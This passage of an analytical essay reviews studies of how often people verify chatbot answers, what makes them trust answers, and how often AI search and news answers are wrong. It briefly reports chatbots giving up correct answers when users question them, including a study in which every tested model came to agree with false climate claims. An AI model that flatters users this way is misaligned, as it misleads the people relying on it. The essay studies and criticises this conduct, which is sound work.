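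People also overstate how often they check because they think they ought to. In F-Secure's survey, 90 per cent said that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility, and people tend to exaggerate how often they do what they consider their duty. They are also more likely to remember looking something up than the many answers they accepted without checking. In the same survey, 36 per cent said they rarely or never check, but only 31 per cent said they had relied on an answer without checking it. Some of those who don't check may use chatbots only for fun, but others have probably forgotten relying on an unchecked answer or don't like to admit it.

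In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) observed 30 adults over Zoom in the summer of 2023. They asked each participant to use both Google and Bing Chat to advise a friend on questions such as whether to buy an expensive juice detox kit. Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that later became Copilot, cited its sources. Half the participants clicked on those sources, but the researchers acknowledge that the study setting probably made people try harder.

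The same 30 people used Google and Bing Chat under observation. All of them consulted at least three sources when using Google, but with Bing Chat many just judged the answer in front of them. A dozen said they trusted it because machines are more objective than people. One participant said, "It never occurred to me to go into the sources it gave".

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's suggested answer. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and could use any other source. The researchers recorded checking with a browser extension that logged the pages participants opened.

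The researchers report that 87 per cent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but this includes people who only sent another message to the same chatbot. Twenty-eight per cent opened no other source during the whole task. Checking was largely a personal habit. Eighty-two people opened at least one page that wasn't AI-generated for every question, and 63 never did. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open such pages, a pattern that Pyae did not detect in self-reports. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers, so noticing errors did not appear to be what prompted them to check.

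People still relied too much on the chatbot even though the means of checking were one click away. Half of the participants had a warm chatbot, which used emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!". When the answer was wrong, the odds of agreeing with the warm chatbot were about twice those for the neutral one. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere, so it may have influenced how they weighed conflicting information. The result on agreement needs repeating, because it was only moderately strong and was not statistically significant when right and wrong answers were combined. The sample was also unusual, since most people who began the survey quit when they learned they had to install the tracking extension.

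### Which of these steps are verification

A step helps someone find out whether an answer is true only if its result is likely to be different when the answer is wrong. Several things that people call checking do badly on this test:

| Step | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot "are you sure?" | A slip that the model corrects on a second attempt | Any mistake that the model repeats |
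| Rephrasing the question | A guess that changes each time | A mistake that is common in the training text |
| Asking a second chatbot | A mistake peculiar to the first | A mistake that both take from the same pages |
| Confirming that a linked page exists | An invented source | A real page that doesn't support the answer |
| Reading the linked page | A misreported source | A faithful summary of a bad source |
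| Reading an independent, reliable source | Most of the errors above | A mistake that good sources share |

Asking "are you sure?" is the weakest of these checks. If a chatbot has given six grams as the limit for paracetamol, it produces its reassurance the same way it produced the figure, without consulting anything new unless it runs a search. It may also abandon a correct answer when a user questions it. One woman told F-Secure that she doubted the chatbot's overall reliability because it tended to agree with her corrections. One in five of the users who check answers told F-Secure that they ask the same chatbot again.

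Rephrasing the question is a little better because it can expose a guess, as when OpenAI's researchers got a different dissertation title each time they asked. Agreement between replies is much less informative than disagreement, because a model that has learned a mistake may well repeat it. Asking clarifying questions or changing the prompt was the most common technique in DRCF's survey, at 26 per cent. Roughly three-quarters of users had done something on the list, but some of them may have done only this and never compared an answer with anything outside the chatbot.

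F-Secure found that 35 per cent of users had used AI to fact-check AI, and it dismisses the practice as no real verification. This goes too far, because two models with different training won't make all the same mistakes. Yazan and colleagues recommend consulting other AI tools, since the participants who did so most were the most accurate overall. But participants were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more AI sources than they usually did, so people who seek second opinions may just be more accurate anyway. Consulting other AI sources was also associated with greater accuracy when the first chatbot was right, but made no detectable difference when it was wrong and a check would have been most useful.

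Confirming that a link works would catch fake websites like those a teenager interviewed by Warren and colleagues had found. Reading the page would also catch misleading summaries, such as the Google summary that reversed a study's finding about the risks of abortion. The Technion participants who opened Bing Chat's sources were mostly checking whether the chatbot had summarised them accurately, which Dabran-Zivan and colleagues call "representation evaluation".

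This check is real but limited, because the chatbot chooses the evidence for its own answer. If Bing Chat had accurately summarised a page by a company that sells detox kits, the summary would have passed the check and the friend might have wasted her money. Only 12 of the 30 participants mentioned judging Bing Chat by the quality of the sources it cited, and they did so mostly by recognising a website's name.

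Dabran-Zivan and colleagues suggest that users should ask the chatbot about its evidence and its sources' expertise. None of their participants did this, although the researchers had introduced the idea beforehand. Such questions could lead users to useful new pages, but a user who just accepts the chatbot's reasons for choosing a source has not verified anything.

Many people check an answer against what they already know. Just over half of F-Secure's respondents who check answers do this, as did 27 of the 30 Technion participants, counting those who judged whether an answer sounded plausible. This works very well for a pharmacist reading about paracetamol, but someone who asked because they didn't know the dose limit can rule out only absurd figures this way.

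Looking for an independent source is usually the best option, but it can also fail. Participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues mostly did their own searches, and only 1 per cent of the ordinary web pages they visited came from the chatbot's links. Yet those who opened more of these pages were no more accurate. This is partly because the researchers chose questions on which websites disagree. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many websites wrongly put elephants first. A participant whose chatbot had suggested elephants could search the web, find a page that agreed and choose the wrong answer with more confidence. Doses of common medicines are much easier to check, because official leaflets agree with one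 another and anyone who reads one will see that six grams is wrong.

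## Whether thinking an answer was checked makes people rely on it

People who think that someone has checked a chatbot's answers may act on those answers more readily than other people do. The belief might be the reason, or these people might simply like chatbots and so be inclined both to think well of how the answers are produced and to follow them. Researchers can't easily separate these explanations with a survey, but they can with an experiment. They show everyone the same answer, tell a random half that a person has checked it, and see whether that half acts on it more often.

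Few researchers have come close to testing whether people rely on an answer more when they think it was checked. Most varied something that only hints at a check, such as a link or a confidence score, and many asked people how much they trusted the answer without observing whether they used it.

### Telling people that a doctor was involved

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran the closest test. They showed people short written exchanges in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux and got a single reply. Everyone read the same replies, but some people were told that a doctor had written them, some that an AI chatbot had, and some that AI and a doctor had produced them together. The last description was true, since ChatGPT had drafted the replies and a doctor had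 edited them and checked them for accuracy.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 1,050 people from about 60 countries and then with 1,230 people chosen to represent the UK population. Both times, people rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic when they thought a doctor alone had written it. In the first study, the reliability ratings for the doctor and the AI differed by a modest 0.28 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings vary). The UK participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved.

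Telling people that a doctor was involved did not restore their trust in AI advice. In both studies, people rated advice said to come from AI with a doctor no better than advice said to come from AI alone. This counts against the premise that people are readier to follow a chatbot's reply if they think someone, such as a doctor, has checked it. A small effect remains possible. With 350 people per group, the first study could have missed an increase of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation, though the second study makes an increase that large less likely.

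The label in the UK study did indicate that the advice had been checked, since it attributed the advice to an AI chatbot, "revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor". But the mention of AI may have reduced trust as much as the doctor's revision increased it. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports that 1,276 adults thought less of a doctor who used AI, even if only for administration. Their average rating of the doctor's trustworthiness fell from 3.88 to 3.66, and their willingness to make an appointment from 3.61 to 3.32. Using AI for administration has no bearing on whether a diagnosis is right, so the mere mention of AI seems to make a doctor less reassuring. Reis and colleagues also cite a study in which people trusted the combination of human and AI more once they were assured that humans would keep the final decision.

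Reis and colleagues measured behaviour only once, at the end of the UK study, when participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the replies. One group was told that the service used AI and that a licensed doctor reviewed every response and revised it if necessary. In that group, 22.9 per cent saved the link, compared with 18.5 per cent of those told the replies came from AI alone and 19.3 per cent of those told they came from a doctor alone. The difference between the two AI groups is in the direction we would expect if people rely more on answers they think were checked, but chance could easily produce a difference that size in groups of 410. Saving a link also shows curiosity about a service more than reliance on its advice.

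About one in ten people who finished the UK study could not correctly say afterwards who had supposedly written the advice, and the researchers excluded them. Chatbot users have no reason to expect a memory test, so they would probably pay even less attention to a line about who had checked an answer.

Later experiments also show a preference for human advice but provide little evidence about the effect of human review. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, gave 1,502 American adults advice attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People found the human nurse's advice more credible, but no group read AI advice that a human had checked. *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians* notes that few studies in medicine have systematically compared AI, humans, and AI with human involvement.

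Landrum and colleagues show that people judge advice by its content as well as its source. Advice that matched common sense, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort, seemed more credible than accurate advice that didn't, such as treating acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Whether advice matched common sense mattered about as much as who gave it, and sometimes more. Readers who believe an answer was checked will therefore still weigh that against whether it sounds right to them. People who were more sceptical of medicine also rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less so, so a doctor's approval might not reassure them at all.

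The best evidence that people rely more on an answer they think was checked comes from *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026). Zhu, Stroud and colleagues asked 340 American patients about an imaginary smartwatch app that uses AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They varied eight items on the app's information label, including whether it said the patient's own health care provider had verified the results.

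When patients chose between pairs of labels, the statement raised the probability that they would trust the app by 15.5 percentage points. It raised the probability that they would use it by 17.9 points, more than any other item did. When patients rated labels one at a time, the statement also lowered by about a quarter the odds that they would agree with "I would seek a second opinion". A second opinion is itself a check, so patients who thought someone had already checked felt less need for another. Across all the labels, 63 per cent of responses still agreed that they would seek one.

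Several differences could explain why Zhu and colleagues found an effect and Reis and colleagues did not. In Zhu's study, the statement about the app said the patient's own provider had verified the results, while the doctor in Reis's experiment was a stranger. Zhu's patients also saw labels with and without the statement, which made it hard to miss, while each of Reis's participants saw only one description. Finally, the patients had to choose between two labels, which can turn a slight preference into a large difference in votes. Chatbot users never see checked and unchecked versions of the same answer side by side, so the effect on them would probably be smaller.

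The effect also varied between people. The statement raised the probability of using the app by 25 percentage points among patients who knew little about AI, compared with 10 points among those who knew it well. Among people aged 55 or over, the increase was 30 points. If the same holds for chatbots, mistakenly believing that an answer was checked would do the most harm to older people and those who know little about AI.

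Approval by a regulator raised trust in the app by 19.3 points, about as much as the provider's verification did, given the margins of error. Regulators approve the device as a whole and don't check individual patients' readings. These patients evidently gave good evidence about a system about as much weight as a check on their own result. Chatbot users who do the same could still rely on answers after learning that nobody checks them individually, because they think the chatbot has passed its tests.

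### Links and explanations

Chatbots rarely claim that anyone has checked an answer, but they often show links, which many users take as a sign that the answer is accurate. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested how citations affected trust among 303 people. Each person typed ten questions of their own into a website and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five could easily be due to chance.

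Ding and colleagues added the citations after ChatGPT had written its answers, by putting each answer into a search engine and attaching the top results. Some participants instead saw random citations, which were pages found for other people's questions. The researchers report that trust rose even with random citations, but their estimates suggest that most of the gain disappeared. Having citations added 0.39 points, and random ones took away 0.27, which leaves a gain of 0.12. An effect that small is uncertain, particularly because the analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten of them.

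Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, and did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. They trusted those 193 answers less. Ding and colleagues had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. The result fits that idea, but it doesn't show that looking at citations lowers trust, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to look. Participants who uncovered a random citation did not trust the next few answers any less.

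In a much larger experiment at MIT, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Aral and colleagues also tested links. They report that links and citations, even incorrect or invented ones, increased trust in AI search results. The increase was larger among people with less education and people who worked outside technology.

Trusting an answer because it has links is harmful only if it leads people to accept wrong answers, and another experiment found the opposite. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans eight factual questions, each with an answer from an imaginary chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers recorded how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

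| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Participants who saw only the answer agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

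This is compatible with the finding that even random citations raise trust, because both effects appear in the data from Kim and colleagues. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised participants' average rating of its justification from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. Their confidence in their own final answer also rose, from 4.92 to 5.43, yet they gave the wrong answer less often. If Kim and colleagues had asked only for ratings, as Ding and colleagues did, they would have concluded that sources make people trust wrong answers more.

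This is probably because some people opened the sources and found the right answer there. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants who inspected a citation saw only a web address, which could look irrelevant but couldn't contradict the answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37 per cent of the time if they opened a source, 24 per cent if they had sources but ignored them, and 20 per cent if they had none. Opening a source may not account for the whole gap between the first two groups, since careful people may be both more likely to click and more likely to be right. Reading the sources also can't explain why participants who ignored them did slightly better than those who had none.

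Links therefore seem to reassure people who see them and correct some of the people who open them. Which effect is larger depends on how many people click and what they find. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened a source about a quarter of the time when they had the chance, and 189 of the 308 never did. People using Google click on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1 per cent of visits, so most readers probably get only the reassurance.

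Chatbots usually give an explanation with their links. When participants saw both, they agreed with 77 per cent of wrong answers, almost the same as when they saw only the answer. The explanation appears to have removed most of the benefit of the sources.

Explanations don't fit the second premise well, because they raised reliance on wrong answers without suggesting that anyone had checked them. An explanation only makes an answer look well founded. Some participants did examine the reasoning, but agreement with the wrong answer was still 70 per cent when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent. One of Theta's contradictory explanations put more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil, then gave the two populations as about 430 million and 213 million, which makes Brazil's share about half.

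*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar effect of explanations. Participants who had an AI-written explanation accepted AI answers more often, and trusted the AI more, than those who had only a PDF to consult. Another aid, TopK (usually a list of best-matching passages), led people to rely on the answers less, sometimes too little. Participants did not trust the AI-written explanation itself more than the other aids. The researchers suggest that people accepted answers more often when there was an explanation, concluded from this that the AI must be accurate, and so trusted it more. If so, trust was partly a result of reliance rather than its cause.

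### Confidence labels and tone

A confidence score suggests more strongly than a link that something has assessed the answer. One young woman interviewed by Warren and colleagues took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had double-checked. The researchers warn that a user who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" is likely to check less than one who reads it as an 85 per cent chance of being right. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

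Their experiment with answers about plants, physics and a drug dose did test how such signs affect trust. Some answers had a confidence label or percentage, some had source icons, and some had no sign. The type of sign accounted for only about 0.3 per cent of the variation in trust. Labels such as "high confidence" produced the most trust and percentages the least, although most of the people interviewed had said they preferred percentages. Several signs produced no more trust than showing no sign.

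A small effect can still matter if people are bad at judging the answers for themselves. The researchers randomly assigned each answer a sign of high or low confidence. Participants rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when they saw high confidence and 3.62 when they saw low confidence. Their ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by about the same amount.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right, and the signs no longer affected trust. A chatbot user at home, though, doesn't usually find out whether an answer was right until after acting on it, if at all. Learning the truth also lowered trust more among people who had seen a high-confidence sign than among those who had seen a low-confidence one, so a company that labels wrong answers "high confidence" risks losing users who find out.

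People trusted medical answers less than the others, whatever sign accompanied them. But they still rated the accuracy of the drug answers at about 3.6 out of 5, close to the rating of about 3.7 for gardening and physics, even though half of the drug answers gave far too high a dose.

Participants only had to give an opinion about a screenshot. They had no decision to make and no source to open, which may be why the signs had so little effect. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure reliance, but they cite experiments that did. In one, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" affected reliance and trust. In another, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones.

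A friendly tone can also increase reliance, though it is not evidence that an answer was checked. Participants relied more on the warm chatbot tested by Yazan and colleagues, but only seven of the 199 mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of those seven counted it against the chatbot. Most people were presumably unaware of any effect. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.78 out of 7, so the experiment may understate the difference between a friendly chatbot and a truly impersonal one.

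Yazan and colleagues cite other evidence that style affects judgement. Takayanagi and colleagues found that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. Anderl and colleagues found that people considered information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies in the conversation.

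### From trust in an answer to belief in a check

These experiments show that researchers can change how much people trust an answer without changing the answer. To support the second premise, the experiments would also have to show that trust leads to reliance, and that the trust comes from believing the answer was checked.

The first of these links is reasonably well supported. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who trusted chatbots more were more likely to be right when the chatbot was right and wrong when it was wrong. A person one standard deviation higher in trust had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. But the researchers measured trust after the questions, so agreeing with the chatbot throughout may have led people to report more trust. General trust also mattered less than whether people thought a particular question was too hard for the chatbot.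 And a feature can raise people's confidence ratings while leading them to adopt fewer wrong answers, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

There is much less evidence that the trust comes from a belief about checking. A link could raise trust in several ways:

- The reader thinks that someone has compared the answer with the linked page.
- The reader thinks the answer came from that page, without supposing that anyone compared the two.
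- The reader recognises a respected name in the address.
- The reader feels safe because checking is possible.
- The reader is used to good writing having references, and the answer looks like good writing.

Only the first of these is a belief in a prior check. Ding and colleagues favour a "social proof" explanation, in which a citation signals that some other source endorses the answer. This resembles believing in a check, but a source can agree with an answer that nobody has compared with it. One participant in a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues took a citation to imply that the information came from the source, which is a belief about where the answer came from. All five readers might give the same trust rating, but telling them that nobody had checked the answer would probably change the first reader's mind far more than the last one's.

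To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask people what they thought had happened to the answer before it appeared, and then test whether links raise reliance by changing that belief. None of the experiments described here did this. Pyae found a similar gap in earlier work on AI advice, none of which directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use. Most of those studies had people accept or reject a single recommendation, whereas a chatbot user can rephrase the question, ask for more detail and combine parts of several replies.

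People also give reasons for relying on chatbots that have nothing to do with checking. One participant in the study by Yazan and colleagues wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". This trust comes from habit, and it is partly reasonable if most of the answers have been right. Nineteen of the 199 participants said they trusted chatbots by default. The researchers sorted responses by whether they mentioned fact-checking, default trust or warmth, so remarks about answers having already been checked could have gone uncounted.

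Believing that an answer was checked could still increase people's reliance on it, alongside habit, a friendly tone and fluent explanations. But those other influences limit how much correcting the belief could reduce reliance. A user who learns that nobody checked the answer will still find it friendly, well explained and similar to many answers that turned out to be right.

People probably rely more on an answer when they hear that someone they know has checked it. The heart-monitor patients who read that their own provider had verified the results felt less need for a second opinion. It is doubtful that people rely more on an AI's advice when the doctor who revised it is a stranger. No experiment yet gives a good estimate of how most chatbot users' vague assumptions about checking affect their reliance, and the effect could be close to zero or large enough to matter.

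### An experiment that would test the premise

Researchers could get such an estimate with ordinary methods. They would first ask several thousand chatbot users what happens to an answer before it appears, placing the question among unrelated ones so that it didn't stand out. A week or two later, the same people would answer factual questions that few of them could answer unaided. They would see a chatbot's suggestion for each question, and half the suggestions would be wrong. They would earn a bonus for each correct answer and be free to look it up elsewhere. The topics should be harmless, like the trivia that Kim and colleagues used, because it would be unethical to tell participants that a pharmacist had approved a dangerous dose.

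Each participant would see one of four notices, assigned at random:

| Notice with the answer | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | To measure reliance on answers as they normally appear |
| "Nobody has checked this answer" | To see whether removing the belief lowers reliance |
| "A person has checked this answer" | To see whether adding the belief raises reliance |
| "This chatbot did well in tests" | To see whether any good news about accuracy works equally well |

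The researchers would record whether people opened another source and whether they adopted the wrong answers. They should ask about trust and expected accuracy only at the end, so that the questions don't prompt people to check. Some participants would see a false claim that a person had checked a wrong answer, and the researchers would have to tell them afterwards that nobody had checked it.

The most important comparison is between no notice and "Nobody has checked this answer", because the premise is that people already believe, mistakenly, that somebody checks the answers. Reis and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues tested whether telling people about a human check increased their trust, but neither group tried to correct an existing belief that answers are checked. If the premise is right, the notice should reduce reliance on wrong answers mainly among people who had said earlier that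 somebody checks them. If it has just as much effect on people who had never thought about the matter, it is working as a general warning.

The experiment would need about 400 people in each group being compared to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. If only one user in five believes that somebody checks the answers, researchers would have to recruit about 4,000 people to find enough believers for the most important comparison alone. Warren and colleagues recruited more than 5,000 people for their experiment.

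## When leaving an answer unchecked is a mistake

Acting on an unchecked answer is often sensible, as with a film's running time. The third premise, that answers are wrong often enough to matter, therefore depends on what people use them for as well as on the error rate. One wrong answer in a hundred may be trivial for film times but alarming for doses of medicine.

### When a check is worth making

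A user should check an answer when:

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × loss if acted on > cost of checking

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can cancel a holiday without losing the £2,000 she has paid, and that answers to such questions are wrong 5 per cent of the time. Phoning the travel company would take time she values at £10 and would expose a wrong answer 80 per cent of the time. The call would save her £80 on average (0.05 × 0.8 × £2,000), which is more than the value of her time, so she should make it. If a hundred people in her position acted without checking, five would lose a total of £10,000. If all hundred phoned, the calls would take £1,000 worth of their time and prevent £8,000 of those losses.

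Now suppose she thinks someone checks the chatbot's answers before she sees them, and so puts the chance of error at 0.2 per cent. The same call now seems worth only £3.20, so she skips it. Her reasoning is sound, but her estimate of the chance of error is too low, and skipping the call costs her £70 on average.

| Decision | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Value of the check | Worth £10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
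| Holiday, actual error rate | 5% | £2,000 | £80 | Yes |
| Holiday, user thinks the answer was checked | 0.2% | £2,000 | £3.20 | Seems not |
| Recipe | 5% | £5 | 20p | No |

The call is worth its cost if more than one answer in 160 is wrong. A mistaken belief about checking harms her only if it lowers her estimate of the error rate below that level. If she thought 1 per cent of answers were wrong, she would still value the call at £16 and make it.

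Leaving an answer unchecked is a mistake only if the answer contains an error that would lead to a harmful action. If a chatbot gives the daily limit for paracetamol as three grams, which is too low, the worst likely result is a headache that lasts longer. If it gives the limit as six grams, a reader who takes that much could damage their liver.

An answer is *high-stakes* if acting on an error in it could cause a loss large enough to justify the cost of a check, even if such answers are rarely wrong. If one in a hundred is wrong and a check finds 80 per cent of errors, the loss has to be more than 125 times the cost of the check, or £1,250 for a £10 phone call. An answer is also high-stakes if the loss would be grave and irreversible, whoever suffers it.

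The paracetamol question is high-stakes on both counts, even though chatbots very probably get it right. Reading the leaflet takes a minute, which might be worth 25p. Even if only one answer in 10,000 were dangerously wrong, reading the leaflet would be worthwhile if the harm were worse than losing about £3,100, and liver failure is far worse.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule can be wrong about errors that the reader has little chance of finding. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes a Google summary that gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The museum opened in May 1986. The summary linked to a Facebook page that didn't give the date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. A reader who opened all three would at best have been unsure which year was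 right.

If the woman's phone call had only a 5 per cent chance of exposing a wrong answer, it would be worth £5, too little to justify making it under the rule. But she would still have one chance in twenty of losing £2,000. She should find a better check, or put off cancelling until she has one.

The rule also doesn't account for checks that make things worse, because a chatbot can abandon a right answer when a user questions it. Every model tested did this on climate questions in a study backed by UNESCO and University College London, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026). Asking the chatbot to look again at the evidence seems safer, probably because the request doesn't hint at which answer the user wants. Mike Caulfield, a digital-literacy researcher quoted in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026),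 says this usually produces a better response.

Multiplying chances by losses also gives the same average loss, £100, for a 5 per cent chance of losing £2,000 and a 0.005 per cent chance of losing £2 million. Most people would fear the second much more, because they could never recover from it. People buy insurance for this reason, although on average it pays out less than it costs. When a loss is irreversible, a check before acting is also the last chance to catch the error, so it is worth more than this calculation implies.

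Sometimes the loss falls on other people. Suppose the woman booked the holiday for a club, and only £50 of the £2,000 is hers. If she counts only her own money, the phone call is worth £2, so she skips it. The call is still worth £80 to the club as a whole, but the other members may not know that she asked a chatbot.

An error can also reach many people at once. If 10,000 people read the same recipe, each with £5 of ingredients at risk, each is right not to spend £10 checking it. But together they could lose £50,000, and checking the recipe once before anyone saw it would be worth £2,000. This is a good argument for the company to check answers in advance, even on trivial subjects.

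A model's replies can vary, so a single check might not cover all 10,000 readers, but errors from a shared source can repeat. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post saying he had won an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google listed him first among technology journalists known for competitive eating, and other people who asked would presumably have seen the same answer.

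### How often current systems are wrong

At the request of the New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches taken from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. The Overviews were right 85 per cent of the time in October 2025 and 91 per cent in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model, so the share of wrong answers fell by two-fifths.

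Google replied that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors, Oumi used one AI to grade another, and the questions don't resemble what people search for. Oumi answers that Google's models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version of it are within about 3 per cent of each other, so errors in the questions probably explain little of the result. Oumi also had people check a small sample of the AI graders' work.

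Google's complaint about the choice of questions is more serious. Ortiz reports in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that OpenAI kept only questions that had made one of two older models hallucinate, which makes the test harder than ordinary searching. The test is also easier in one way, because every question has a single undisputed answer that doesn't change, unlike many questions about money or health. The 9 per cent error rate is therefore a fair estimate for obscure facts but not for other kinds of questions.

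The New York Times also reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which is almost certainly too high. The figure comes from applying the error rate to all of Google's five trillion searches a year, but many searches produce no Overview. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7 per cent of them. At that rate, Google would give about seven million wrong answers an hour, and even this assumes that it gets ordinary searches wrong as often as difficult trivia.

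The Overviews became more accurate, but their links became less useful for checking them. Oumi found that the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37 to 56 per cent. It also found that a third of individual claims were unsupported, whereas Xu and colleagues found 11 per cent. Part of the gap probably arises because Oumi compared each claim with the passage Google had highlighted, while Xu and colleagues used the text of the whole page. The two studies also used different searches. An unsupported claim may well be true, but a reader can't confirm it by following the links.

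The best-known figure on news comes from the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which found that 45 per cent of AI answers had a significant problem. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found significant sourcing problems in 31 per cent of answers and significant accuracy problems in 20 per cent, so fewer than half of the answers with a significant problem had one with accuracy. Broadcasters compete with these products for readers, which might make their journalists grade more harshly.

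The answers date from May and June 2025, so they are weak evidence about current systems. The EBU was still quoting the figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a more recent test, in which academic researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC news stories in February 2026. The three best chatbots answered 94 to 96 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly. When the chatbots answered in their own words, as they do for ordinary users, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower. All six did worst in Hindi, averaging 79 per cent on multiple choice against about 90 per cent in the other five languages and regions, so an overall average can badly mislead a particular user.

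The researchers chose the BBC partly because search tools find its pages easily. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper behind the audit, calls this a best case for retrieval. But the BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its pages, which puts the chatbots of companies that comply at a disadvantage.

The chatbots did much worse when the researchers added a small false detail to the question. Grok 4 still answered correctly 70 per cent of the time, but GPT-5 only 19 per cent. People often ask questions that contain a mistake, especially about subjects they don't know well.

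Yet chatbots handled false premises well in an experiment that NPR ran in July 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. One was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery; in fact, Russia had shelled it. The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that they failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers. Search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results, even though a page needed only one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood to pass. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made search look worse. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did.

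Earlier fact-checking may explain much of the difference between the two tests. NewsGuard had already published or prepared corrections of the propaganda, while the Stanford researchers had made up their false details for the test. In separate research that Abu-Fadel describes, models rejected 93 per cent of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76 per cent of those that none had. A chatbot's reply can therefore benefit from people's earlier checks, even though nobody has checked the reply itself.

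A chatbot has more chances to make a mistake in a longer answer. *Introducing NewsBench*, the company Forum AI's account of its own test, reports that about 30 per cent of answers on news topics contained at least one factual error, such as a wrong date or number. This can happen even when a chatbot is highly accurate on single facts. If an answer makes twelve independent claims and each is 97 per cent likely to be right, there is a 31 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. Most such errors won't affect what the reader does.

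Some errors are especially hard for readers to notice. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive subjects. But the chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current, or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Someone in Scotland who reads a correct account of the English rule has no obvious reason to doubt it.

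The woman's phone call is worth making if more than one answer in 160 is wrong. These tests found errors far more often than that, although none of them measures how often a typical user gets a wrong answer. The third premise is therefore probably true for many high-stakes questions. It is mostly false for recipes and film times, because even one wrong answer in ten would rarely justify a check.

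### The case for relying on unchecked answers

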